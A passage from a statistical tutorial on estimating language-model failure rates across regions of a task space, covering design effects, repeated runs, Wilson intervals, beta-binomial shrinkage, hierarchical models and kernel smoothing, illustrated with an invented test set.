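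Kaur points out that the queries represent ordinary use and that real attackers' prompts might be much closer to the benchmarks. Even so, a clean benchmark result alone puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, because a model can pass every test prompt and fail on most real ones if its failures lie where the benchmark has no prompts.

### Variants of one template

Prompt counts also overstate coverage when many prompts come from one template, such as a word problem with different names and numbers. A model that misinterprets the problem will probably fail on most of its variants, so testing a fifth variant adds little information beyond the first.

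Suppose that prompts come in groups of m, that each outcome has variance σ², and that any two outcomes in a group have correlation r. The variance of a group's total is mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

Independent prompts would give σ²/m, so the square bracket is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. Statisticians call it the design effect. The effective number of prompts, meaning the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information, is

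n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)r].

If the 15 laboratory prompts were five variants of each of three templates, with r = 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 15 prompts would carry as much information as 5 independent prompts, and the standard error of the 33% failure rate would rise from 12 points to 21. Writing more variants of the same three templates would barely help, because they could never carry more information than six independent prompts.

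The correlation can be even higher in practice. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many variants of each school mathematics problem. The success rates of variants from the same template had a correlation of 0.74. Qiu averaged 16 answers per variant, and single answers would be less correlated because they are noisier. The table shows how the score changed when Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from fewer and fewer templates.

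| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Share of "95%" intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The intervals treat all 100 problems as independent, so they stay about equally wide while the real uncertainty more than triples. With r = 0.74, the design effect for ten variants per template is 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. In Qiu's held-out data, the simple formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow 2.8-fold, but it grew 3.5-fold. Drawing 100 different templates used up a large share of those available, so the scores in that case were unusually stable.

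Some groupings reduce the effective sample size much less. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and the typical correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Even so, forty tasks from two repositories provided only as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random, because the groups were large.

A tester can't estimate r well from three templates, or at all from one. Qiu found that results from ten earlier systems on SWE-bench predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. So a tester can estimate r from earlier models or from better-covered parts of the same test set.

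Another option is to remove near-copies. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) selects prompts so that no two are too similar, which removed 25–48% of them at the higher thresholds tested. In about 84% of configurations, the remaining prompts gave almost the same ranking of 66 models as the full benchmarks. That is useful for leaderboards, but a failure map needs accurate failure rates in each region, and near-copies still provide some information about those rates.

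### More prompts or more answers per prompt

Running the model several times on the same prompt is cheaper than writing new prompts, but it reduces only part of the uncertainty. If a tester collects R answers to each of N independent prompts, the variance of the average failure rate is

(B + W/R) / N,

where B is the variance of the prompts' own failure probabilities pᵢ and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these the data variance and the prediction variance. More prompts reduce both. More answers per prompt reduce only W/R, the part due to chance in the model's answers.

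Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts for 16 models on 99 programming problems. They ran each problem five times with each of two instruction styles. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so repetition could remove little random variation. Even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The researchers used a fairly low randomness setting, and repetition would probably help more at higher settings.

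The design effect applies here too, with the answers to each prompt forming a group. The median correlation between runs was 0.744. If it were the same for Swahili dialogue, five answers to each of the ten prompts would give as much information as single answers to 12.6 different prompts, which is less than the same 50 answers would give if each came from a different prompt. Unlimited answers to the ten prompts would raise the equivalent only to 13.4.

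But good prompts can be expensive, especially in a language that few testers speak. Zhou, Wen and colleagues derive the number of answers per prompt that gives the most precision for the money:

R = √[(W/B) × (cost of a prompt / cost of an answer)].

With their pooled ratio of W/B = 0.28, a prompt that costs as much as 100 answers is worth answering about five times. Repetition also helps find prompts that the model fails only occasionally, as Broadwater and Broadwater did with 150 answers per prompt.

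A report should state which unit it counts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reduces 670 judged answers to 52 distinct prompts before calculating its uncertainty. Kaur describes a less clear case, in which Anthropic's documentation for its older model Claude 2 reported a harmful result on 4 of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, so the figure estimates how many prompts can produce harm rather than the share of answers that were harmful, which is what users would experience.

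Adding more prompts or answers cannot correct a poor scoring rule. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about the scoring method and the randomness setting, and recommends reporting how much the result changes when these change.

### When to leave an area blank

A reasonable rule is to leave an area blank if its prompts could easily all succeed despite a failure rate that would matter. Let p* be the lowest rate that the map must not miss. If the true rate is p*, then n independent prompts all succeed with probability (1 − p*)ⁿ. Keeping this at or below 5% requires

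n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p*).

This comes to 14 prompts if p* is 20%, 29 if it is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%. The tester should compare these numbers with the effective number of prompts. Kaur notes that this is an approximation, but it is much safer than using the raw count.

With p* = 20%, the map would leave Swahili dialogue blank and show laboratory safety, which has 15 prompts. If those 15 prompts came from three templates and counted as only five, laboratory safety would be blank too. With p* = 10%, foreign-language contracts would also be blank, since 25 prompts are too few. The default minimum of ten prompts per cluster in *faultmap* is a bit too low for a tester who must not miss a 20% failure rate.

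On a map without topic boundaries, the tester can count the effective prompts within some distance D of each location. The tester can use the held-out check from the previous section to set D to the greatest distance at which neighbours still predict failures better than the overall rate does.

A blank area on the map should omit the failure rate but still show the failures, because someone should read the five laboratory failures even without a percentage. It also helps to mark which blank areas users visit often, because those need new test prompts most urgently.

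### The mix inside a region

Even a region with plenty of prompts can have a misleading rate if the test contains a different mix from real use. Suppose the model failed 4 of 80 easy medical prompts and 14 of 20 hard ones. The rates are 5% and 70%, and the topic's overall rate is 18% because a fifth of the test prompts are hard. If hard prompts make up 5% of real use, the rate in use is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 70% = 8.25%.

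If they make up half of real use, it is 37.5%. With the same answers, the model could be about as reliable on medical advice as on coding, or far less reliable.

Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of prompts. If prompt i has weight wᵢ, and the outcomes are about equally variable, the number is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

When hard prompts make up half of real use, each one gets four times the weight of an easy one, and the 100 medical prompts are as informative as 64 equally weighted prompts. When hard prompts make up 5% of real use, the 100 are as informative as 88 equally weighted prompts.

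Test prompts can cover the same topics as real queries and still differ in what they ask the model to do. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared about 3,100 benchmark questions on climate change with about 6,100 real queries. Up to 60% of the benchmark questions asked the model to look up a fact, roughly 40 points more than among the real queries. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing. Because much of the benchmark was about atmospheric science, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison within that topic, and the differences in purpose and form of answer remained.

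Some benchmarks are deliberately harder than real use. *K-Bench* describes how WildBench selected 1,024 challenging tasks from over a million chat logs, and how Arena-Hard also searched for hard prompts. Hard prompts help tell strong models apart, but the resulting failure rates are likely higher than ordinary users would see.

Reweighting can correct a known imbalance. When Qiu drew SWE-bench tasks by first picking repositories with equal probability, the average score came out 3 to 4 points too low, and reweighting by difficulty removed most of the error. But weights can't make up for a kind of prompt that the test leaves out entirely, and they also go out of date. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that users' prompts changed significantly over time and differed between groups of users. Groups that differed in how they had adopted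 the model or how much they used it averaged 0.61 on a similarity score, compared with 0.96 for random samples from the same collection.

### Prompts placed where failures were expected

Testers often add prompts because they expect the model to fail on them, perhaps after a user complains. Diggle, Menezes and Su (2010), in *Geostatistical inference under preferential sampling*, study this kind of selection in maps of physical quantities. Sampling is preferential when the choice of locations depends on the values being measured, as when a mining company drills mostly where it expects rich ore. Uneven sampling isn't necessarily preferential. A tester who writes 400 coding prompts because coding is easy to score has an uneven test set, but that choice needn't depend on where the model fails.

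Diggle and colleagues simulated the difference by generating random surfaces with an average height of 4, sampling each at 100 places and predicting the height near the centre. With randomly chosen places, the predictions had almost no bias. When high places were much more likely to be sampled, the predictions were about 1 unit too high on average. When the places were equally clustered but unrelated to the height, there was again no clear bias, although the typical error was about twice as large as with random places. In a second simulation, a weaker preference for high places produced a much smaller bias.

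Prompts that testers added because they expected failures can raise the failure rate of their own region of a failure map and, after smoothing, of neighbouring regions. It helps to record why each prompt is in the test set. If the 20 hard medical prompts came from complaints and the other 80 from a random sample of use, the tester can report their failure rates separately, as 14/20 and 4/80. The pooled rate, 18/100, depends on how many complaints the tester included.

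Some comparisons may remain valid under preferential sampling. *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an extended version of Diggle and colleagues' model, ordinary regression still estimates the effects of recorded features correctly, and only the overall level is biased. For a failure map, this suggests that the difference between the failure rates of short and long prompts could be right even if both rates are too high. But the proof is for continuous measurements with normally distributed variation, so it doesn't directly cover outcomes of 0 and 1.

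### Maps that keep the worst result

Some maps show the worst result a search found in each area instead of the failure rate. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), for example, maps the most harmful result found in each cell of a grid.

A map of observed failures depends on how many times each cell of the task space was tried. If each independent try fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 10%, that chance is 65% for ten tries and 99.5% for 50. Two cells with the same failure rate can therefore look different because one received more tries. Cells with different rates can also look alike. A cell with a 2% rate and 50 tries has a 64% chance of showing a failure, about the same as a cell with a 10% rate and ten tries.

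The same thing happens with graded scores. If a judge's scores contain random errors, the highest of 50 tends to be more exaggerated than the highest of ten. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) correct for the equivalent bias when they combine the best results of several models, which would otherwise overstate what the models can do.

A worst-result map is still useful to someone who needs to know whether a failure is possible, since one reproducible example is enough to show that it is. To make cells comparable, the tester should give each the same number of tries, or at least report how many each got. Even then, dividing failures by tries gives the failure rate in real use only if the tries resemble real use. Tries can also be hard to count. When a tester writes a hundred prompts in a row, each in response to the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole series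 as one try.

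## Estimating a failure rate for each region

After choosing which regions to show, a tester has to estimate a failure rate for each one. The obvious estimate is the raw failure rate, which tends to be most extreme in regions with few prompts.

### Intervals for the raw rates

The usual 95% interval calculates the standard error from the observed rate, p̂, so it collapses to a point when no prompt fails, as with Swahili dialogue. The Wilson interval avoids this by considering every possible true rate p and keeping those that satisfy

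|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), where z = 1.96.

The standard error now comes from p. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

| Topic | Failures / prompts | Raw failure rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 32/400 | 8.0% | 5.7% to 11.1% |
| Mathematics | 25/250 | 10.0% | 6.9% to 14.3% |
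| Summarising | 9/150 | 6.0% | 3.2% to 11.0% |
| Medical advice | 18/100 | 18.0% | 11.7% to 26.7% |
| Tax law | 10/50 | 20.0% | 11.2% to 33.0% |
| Foreign-language contracts | 1/25 | 4.0% | 0.7% to 19.5% |
| Laboratory safety | 5/15 | 33.3% | 15.2% to 58.3% |
| Swahili dialogue | 0/10 | 0.0% | 0.0% to 27.8% |

With ten prompts and a true rate of 10%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate in 93% of tests, and the usual interval in only 65%. Nearly all of the usual interval's misses are tests in which no prompt fails. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) cites a position paper in which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova advise against the usual kind of interval with fewer than a few hundred data points.

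For a region with no failures, the tester can also calculate an exact upper bound. Ten prompts all succeed with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9%.

A failure rate above 25.9% would produce ten successes in ten trials less than one time in 20. The upper end of the Wilson interval is higher, at 27.8%, partly because that interval is two-sided and this bound is one-sided.

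Some tools withhold such results. The evalstats package, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points, so it would give a result for laboratory safety but not for Swahili dialogue. This stops readers from taking 0% as a success, but it also hides the useful fact that a failure rate of 40% is very unlikely.

The intervals for medical advice, tax law and laboratory safety are entirely above the overall rate of 10%. That isn't enough to flag these regions, because a tester who examines many regions will find some that look high by chance.

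### Shrinking each rate towards the average

Intervals show the uncertainty that comes from small samples, but they don't change the 33% estimate for laboratory safety. That estimate is probably too high if the other topics mostly have rates between 4% and 20%. Beta-binomial shrinkage uses the other topics' rates to adjust it.

Suppose that the true rates of the regions vary around a mean μ according to a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve for a region's rate p is proportional to

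p^(μm − 1) × (1 − p)^((1 − μ)m − 1),

where m controls how similar the regions are. A large m means that their true rates lie close together. If a region has y failures in n prompts, the probability of that result is proportional to p^y × (1 − p)^(n − y). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which gives

p^(y + μm − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − y + (1 − μ)m − 1).

This is another beta distribution, called the posterior, and its mean is

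estimate = (y + μm) / (n + m).

The formula treats each region as if the tester had run m extra prompts there and a share μ of them had failed. In the invented test set, μ is 10%, so the estimate is (failures + 0.1m)/(n + m).

| Topic | Raw | m = 20 | m = 50 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8.0% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Summarising | 6.0% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 7.6% |
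| Medical advice | 18.0% | 16.7% | 15.3% | 14.0% |
| Tax law | 20.0% | 17.1% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Foreign-language contracts | 4.0% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Laboratory safety | 33.3% | 20.0% | 15.4% | 13.0% |
| Swahili dialogue | 0.0% | 6.7% | 8.3% | 9.1% |

With m = 20, coding keeps 95% of its distance from the average and laboratory safety keeps 43%, but laboratory safety still has the highest estimate. At m = 50 its estimate is almost level with that of medical advice, and at m = 100 it is below those of both medical advice and tax law. The test results are the same in every column, so which topic appears weakest depends on m.

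The formula should use the effective number of prompts. If the 15 laboratory prompts counted as five, the tester would enter 1.67 failures in 5. The estimate at m = 20 would then be 14.7% instead of 20.0%, which is below the estimate for medical advice.

Shrinkage also narrows the uncertainty. With m = 20, the posterior gives a 95% probability that the Swahili failure rate is below 15.3%, compared with the exact bound of 25.9% from the ten prompts alone. The whole improvement comes from assuming that Swahili dialogue resembles the other topics. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that before seeing any results, the tester has no reason to expect a higher rate in one region than in another. A tester who thinks that models do worse in languages with little training data has such a reason for Swahili. It would then be better to shrink its rate towards the average for those languages,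 or to borrow from neighbouring prompts instead of the overall mean.

### Estimating how strongly to shrink

The tester can estimate m by comparing how much the raw rates vary with how much they would vary by chance. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, derive one way to do this. Let rⱼ be the raw rate of region j, nⱼ its number of prompts, N the total number of prompts and r̄ the overall rate. The observed variation is

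T = Σ nⱼ(rⱼ − r̄)²,

which is 2.55 for the eight topics. If they all had the same true rate, T would average about 7 × 0.0875, or 0.61, where 7 is the number of topics minus one and 0.0875 is the average variance of an outcome within a topic. The excess is 1.93. Dividing it by N − Σnⱼ²/N, which is 742, gives a variance of 0.0026 for the true rates, or a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points. A beta distribution with mean μ has variance μ(1 − μ)/(m + 1), so m is about 34.

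Eight topics are too few to estimate m reliably. Leaving out one topic at a time gives values from 21 (without mathematics) to 51 (without laboratory safety). Another common method chooses the m that makes the observed results most probable. With the mean fixed at 10%, it gives about 45, with an approximate 95% interval from 8 to well over 1,000. The estimated failure rate for laboratory safety is 25% at m = 8 and 10% at m = 1,000. It falls below the estimate for medical advice once m exceeds 51, so we can't tell from the data which of the two topics has the higher failure rate.

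Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when they compare a drug's effect in different groups of patients. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, note that the typical two to five groups provide little information about how much the groups truly differ, so the estimates depend heavily on assumptions made beforehand. Still, in all their simulations, shrunken estimates had a smaller average squared error than raw ones. This suggests that an imperfect m is usually better than no shrinkage, although failure rates may differ much more between topics than drug effects do between groups of patients.

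The tester must also choose the value that the rates shrink towards. The overall rate of 10% mostly reflects coding and mathematics, which have 65% of the prompts. Herlihy and colleagues' formula for the average gives small regions more weight when the true rates vary, and it yields 11.9% here. With m = 34, using 11.9% instead of 10% raises the Swahili estimate from 7.7% to 9.2% and barely changes the coding estimate.

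### Why raw and shrunken maps both mislead

Gelman and Price's argument about radon maps holds even if the statistician knows exactly how the true rates vary, so choosing the right m wouldn't remove the misleading patterns.

It is easy to check their argument with failure rates. Suppose that the true rates follow a beta distribution with mean 10% and m = 20, often written Beta(2, 18). Their standard deviation, τ, is 6.5 points. Across many regions with n prompts each,

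variance of raw rates = τ² × (n + m)/n

variance of shrunken rates = τ² × n/(n + m).

| Prompts per region | Spread of true rates | Spread of raw rates | Spread of shrunken rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 points | 11.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 400 | 6.5 points | 6.7 points | 6.4 points |

For sparsely tested regions, the standard deviation of the estimated failure rates is too high on the raw map and too low on the shrunken one. For well-tested regions, it is about right on both, so the most extreme rates tend to be in sparse regions on a raw map and in dense regions on a shrunken map. In this example, 3.1% of regions have a true failure rate above 25%. With ten prompts per region, 10.5% of the raw rates are above 25%, but only 0.3% of the shrunken rates are.

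Gelman and Price found the same reversal when they simulated deaths from kidney cancer in American counties. The average county had 80,000 people. The 10% of counties with the highest raw rates averaged 16,000 people, and the 10% with the highest shrunken rates averaged 190,000. The simulated maps looked similar to published cancer maps, so Gelman and Price suspected that many of the published patterns came from differences in population size. More elaborate models that use data from nearby counties can reduce the problem but don't remove it.

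A partial remedy is to draw several maps. For each map, the statistician picks a true rate for every region at random from its posterior and highlights the tenth of regions with the highest rates. If the model is correct, a region's chance of being highlighted doesn't depend on its sample size. A region with no data would be highlighted on about one map in ten, and a well-tested region with a very high rate would be highlighted on nearly all of them. Readers should trust only patterns that appear on most maps.

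Showing several maps would suit a tester exploring the results, but Gelman and Price expect most audiences to find them confusing, and they know of no satisfactory map for general use. They suggest showing the uncertainty with hatching or on a second map, and either would work for the confidence layer of a failure map.

### Good estimates, good rankings and a good overall spread

Shrinkage is the right choice for estimating the failure rate in one region. With ten prompts per region and true failure rates drawn from Beta(2, 18), the root mean squared error is 9.3 percentage points for raw rates and 5.3 for shrunken ones. But shrunken rates vary less across regions than the true rates do, so they give a poor estimate of how many regions have a serious weakness.

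Multiplying each region's distance from the average by √(n/(n + m)) instead of n/(n + m) restores the right spread, a standard deviation of 6.5 points, but raises the typical error to 6.0 points.

The estimates alone don't show how likely one region is to be worse than another, so to rank two regions the tester needs to calculate that probability from their posteriors. The chance that laboratory safety has a higher failure rate than medical advice is about 65% at m = 20, 49% at m = 50 and 40% at m = 100. At m = 50, laboratory safety has the slightly higher estimate because its posterior has a longer upper tail, which raises the mean, but medical advice is slightly more likely to have the higher failure rate. When the probabilities are this close to a half, the tester shouldn't rank one region above the other.

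To rank all the regions, a tester can calculate each region's expected rank, counting from the worst, as 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other region has a higher failure rate. Shen and Louis showed in 1998 that no single set of estimates can be best for individual values, ranks and overall spread at once, and proposed a compromise that does fairly well on all three. A tester can avoid the compromise by publishing shrunken rates on the map and calculating ranks and counts separately from the posteriors.

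### Small groups that share attributes

Simple shrinkage relates regions only through their common average, so it ignores what a Swahili medical question has in common with other medical questions and other Swahili prompts. In 2024, Herlihy and colleagues developed a method for groups that combine several attributes, to find out whether an AI system treats some groups of people worse than others.

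They tested it on American hospital records of patients with diabetes, using an AI system that predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days. Four age bands, four racial or ethnic categories and two sexes make 32 groups. In a sample of 5,000, only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. Eight groups had fewer than ten patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

The method, structured regression, predicts each group's rate from:

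- 10 indicators for the separate attributes, such as being Hispanic or being over 80
- 32 indicators for the groups themselves
- 7 other features, such as the number of earlier hospital visits

It chooses the coefficients θ to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (predicted rate − raw rate)² / σ² + λ × Σ|θ|,

where σ² is the variance of the group's raw rate. The first part keeps predictions near the raw rates, especially for large groups, and the second penalises large coefficients. If λ is zero, the group indicators reproduce the raw rates exactly. If λ is very large, every group gets the same rate. Between these extremes, a small group's estimate comes mostly from its attributes unless its own data strongly disagree. Herlihy and colleagues chose λ by testing predictions on held-out data.

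One test of structured regression used 20 samples from a set of 73,988 hospital admissions and compared the estimates with the rates in the full set. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than raw rates on six performance measures, with the largest gain in groups of 25 or fewer. Its 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower than standard intervals and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

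Two older shrinkage methods, James-Stein and empirical Bayes, did about as well on average, but methods with similar average accuracy can give different estimates for individual regions. A failure map needs a method that shrinks sparse regions more, but the paper's version of James-Stein moves every group the same fraction of the way to the average, whatever its size. In the invented test set, that fraction is 17%, so the estimated failure rate for laboratory safety would drop only to 29%, compared with 17% under beta-binomial shrinkage with m = 34.

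Herlihy and colleagues also analysed errors by five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found evidence that race and gender combined to produce errors beyond their separate effects. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers, and the evidence disappeared when they averaged each speaker's results first. Shrinkage doesn't correct a wrong sample size, so the tester has to correct it separately.

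### Hierarchical models for AI tests

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, adapted these ideas to tests of language models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models have several levels, so that a topic can borrow from related topics and a group of topics from the overall average. They work with the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value:

number correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

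log-odds of pⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ).

Like m, the spread σ controls shrinkage, which is strong when σ is small. The method estimates σ together with the topics' rates instead of fixing it first.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Counting every question equally would give an overall score of about 78%, but the hierarchical model's estimate was about 66%, midway between the two success rates. Luettgau and colleagues consider 78% an overestimate caused by the larger number of reasoning questions, though this is true only if coding and reasoning deserve equal weight.

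They also describe ordinary standard errors as misleadingly narrow compared with their 95% intervals. This comparison is unfair because an interval of one standard error either side of the estimate covers only about 68%. Widening the ordinary interval for coding to 1.96 standard errors either side gives 44% to 50%, and theirs is 44% to 49%. With over a thousand questions, the two methods should agree. Sharing information should help when samples are small, but the smallest benchmark in their first two examples has 257 questions.

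A tester using the model on a sparse failure map should check its assumptions about σ. In their example, Luettgau and colleagues assume beforehand that σ is probably below 0.2, with a typical scale of 0.1. Near a failure rate of 10%, σ = 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.9 points between topics, or m of about 1,100. Thousands of coding questions provide enough data to outweigh this assumption, but 15 laboratory questions don't. If σ stayed near 0.1, the estimate for laboratory safety would be about 10.3%, and the map would show almost no variation between topics. Wolbers and colleagues cite a suggested scale of 0.5 for drug effects on a similar logarithmic scale, which corresponds to m of about 43. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the assumptions before using them, which would reveal the problem.

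Their equivalence rule is more troubling. They call two models' results equivalent if the narrower 95% interval lies entirely inside the wider one. On a failure map, Swahili dialogue would count as equivalent to coding, because coding's interval of 5.7% to 11.1% lies inside the Swahili interval of 0% to 27.8%. But ten Swahili prompts are too few to show that the two failure rates are equivalent. To claim equivalence, the tester should choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter and check that the data rule out anything larger.

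Luettgau and colleagues use a beta-binomial model for repeated attempts at the same task, giving each task its own success rate. Separate rates are necessary for their data from GAIA, a test of AI agents, because on most tasks the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. Shrinkage is needed even more when some questions are repeated more often than others. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes tests with such uneven repetition, which end early for easy questions and continue for difficult ones.

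Statistical models that find the regions automatically have their own risks. Llewellyn and colleagues cluster prompts by embedding, give each cluster a single success rate and average over different numbers of clusters. They tested this on two small language models with four sets of adversarial prompts, running each prompt 25 times. The average error in predicting held-out results fell by 4% to 73%. They also found that treating all prompts as independent could overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

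Llewellyn and colleagues split the data so that each test part contained prompts from the same human-labelled groups as the training data, which makes prediction easier than it would be for a new kind of prompt. Their intervals can also be too narrow. For one set of attacks, they estimated a success rate of 26%, with an interval of 24% to 28%, but the same calculation with human-labelled groups gave 20%. Each cluster also starts from a uniform distribution of possible rates, so the method shares information within clusters but doesn't shrink a small cluster's estimate towards those of the others.

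A tester who can't decide on m can show results for a range of values. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of plausible starting assumptions instead of one and reports the range of resulting estimates. It also weights tasks by actual use and calculates the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. In the invented test set, with m = 50, the chance of answering ten medical questions in a row without a failure is about 20%. The paper's model assumes that each task starts in a new session, so it doesn't suit an agent whose earlier mistakes affect its later work.

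As m varies from 20 to 100, the estimated failure rate ranges from 8.1% to 8.4% for coding, 14.0% to 16.7% for medical advice and 13.0% to 20.0% for laboratory safety. These ranges cover only the choice of m, so the map still needs an interval for the chance variation in each region's prompts.

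## Smoothing failure rates across neighbouring prompts

Smoothing adjusts each prompt's estimated failure rate using mainly the results from the nearest prompts, whereas shrinkage pulls every topic's estimate towards the same average, regardless of how similar the topics are. Smoothing is worth doing only if the tester has checked on held-out prompts that neighbouring prompts have similar failure rates.

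The main ways to smooth are weighted averages, Gaussian processes and penalties on the differences between neighbouring regions. They often give similar results where prompts are plentiful, but can differ greatly where there are few or none.

### Weighted averages of nearby outcomes

To estimate the failure rate at a point x in the task space, a tester can average the outcomes of all the prompts, giving the nearest ones the most weight. If yᵢ is 1 when the model failed on prompt i and 0 otherwise, this kernel average is

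estimate at x = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−d(x, xᵢ)²/2h²).

The numerator is the weighted number of failures, and the denominator is the weighted number of prompts. The bandwidth h controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. A prompt at x has a weight of 1, one that is one bandwidth away has a weight of 0.61, and one that is three bandwidths away has a weight of 0.01.

Suppose that all the tax prompts in the invented test set lie at one point, all the contract prompts lie one bandwidth away, and the other topics are too far away to matter. The estimates are

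tax law: (10 + 0.61 × 1) / (50 + 0.61 × 25) = 16.3%

contracts: (1 + 0.61 × 10) / (25 + 0.61 × 50) = 12.8%.

The raw failure rates were 20% for tax law and 4% for contracts. Smoothing moves the contracts rate much further because contracts have half as many prompts. If the two topics were two bandwidths apart, the smoothed rates would be 19.0% for tax law and 7.4% for contracts.

The formula for unequal weights gives the smoothed contracts estimate an effective sample size of 71 prompts, up from 25, but this accounts only for random error. If the true failure rates are 20% and 4%, smoothing makes the contracts estimate 8.8 points too high on average, and adding more tax prompts would increase that bias.

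The kernel average is also a ratio of two densities:

estimate at x = overall failure rate × (density of failures at x / density of all prompts at x).

Medical advice, for example, has 18% of the failures and 10% of the prompts, so its failure rate is the overall rate of 10% multiplied by 18/10, or 18%. Epidemiologists came to the method through this ratio of densities, because a map of disease cases mostly shows where people live. *Tutorial on kernel estimation of continuous spatial and spatiotemporal relative risk* (2017) traces the ratio back to Bithell, who used it to compare cases of a disease with an unevenly distributed population.

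*Kernel estimation of relative risk* (Kelsall and Diggle, 1995) applies kernel estimation to cancer of the larynx in part of Lancashire, England, where four cases near a disused industrial incinerator had raised suspicions. To allow for where people lived, the paper compares the larynx cases with cases of lung cancer, which nobody suspected the incinerator of causing. It estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the densities of the two kinds of case.

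The density of failures and the density of all prompts should usually have the same bandwidth. Smoothing makes a density estimate too low at its peaks and too high in its valleys. If the two densities have the same shape and the same bandwidth, these errors largely cancel when one is divided by the other. With different bandwidths, a dense cluster of prompts could look like a cluster of failures, or like an unusually safe area, even if the failure rate was the same everywhere. The kernel average avoids this problem because it uses the same weights for failures and for all prompts.

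Failure maps have one advantage over many disease maps. An epidemiologist who compares cases with a sample of healthy people chooses how many healthy people to include, so the data reveal only where the risk is relatively high. Lancaster University's *Case-Control Methods* gives the probability that a recorded point is a case as

density of cases / (density of cases + density of controls),

where each density counts points per unit area. This probability depends on the number of controls. A tester has a record of every prompt, including all the successes, so the same formula gives the failure rate itself.

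*Spatial variation in risk* (Kelsall and Diggle, 1998) later treated the problem as a regression with a yes-or-no outcome, using cancer cases and controls in Walsall, England. A failure map can use the same kind of regression, with each prompt's position as the input and success or failure as the outcome.

### A fixed number of neighbours

A fixed bandwidth works badly when coverage is very uneven. A bandwidth wide enough to include ten Swahili prompts might include several hundred coding prompts and average over many different kinds of programming. According to *Symmetric adaptive smoothing regimens for estimation of the spatial relative risk function* (2016), many disease maps need bandwidths that vary from place to place for the same reason.

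The simplest way to vary the bandwidth is to take the share of failures among the k nearest prompts, much as Broadwater and Broadwater did with k = 20. If the failure rate is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/k) however far away the neighbours are, but the average covers a greater distance where prompts are sparse. The 20 neighbours may all be versions of the same task in a well-covered area but include several topics in a sparse one.

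For a new Swahili prompt, the 20 nearest test prompts might be the ten Swahili ones and ten from another topic. The expected failure rate estimate is about 2% if the other ten are foreign-language contracts and about 9% if they are medical questions. The Swahili results are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which topic the embedding places next to Swahili dialogue. Testers should therefore publish the distance to the k-th neighbour alongside the failure rate.

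### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process estimates the failure rate at every point together with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the test prompts. The tester starts with an assumption about how similar the rates at any two points are likely to be, then uses Bayes' rule to update it with the test results. The model has three parts:

1. Each point x has a log-odds of failure, g(x) = ln(p(x)/(1 − p(x))).
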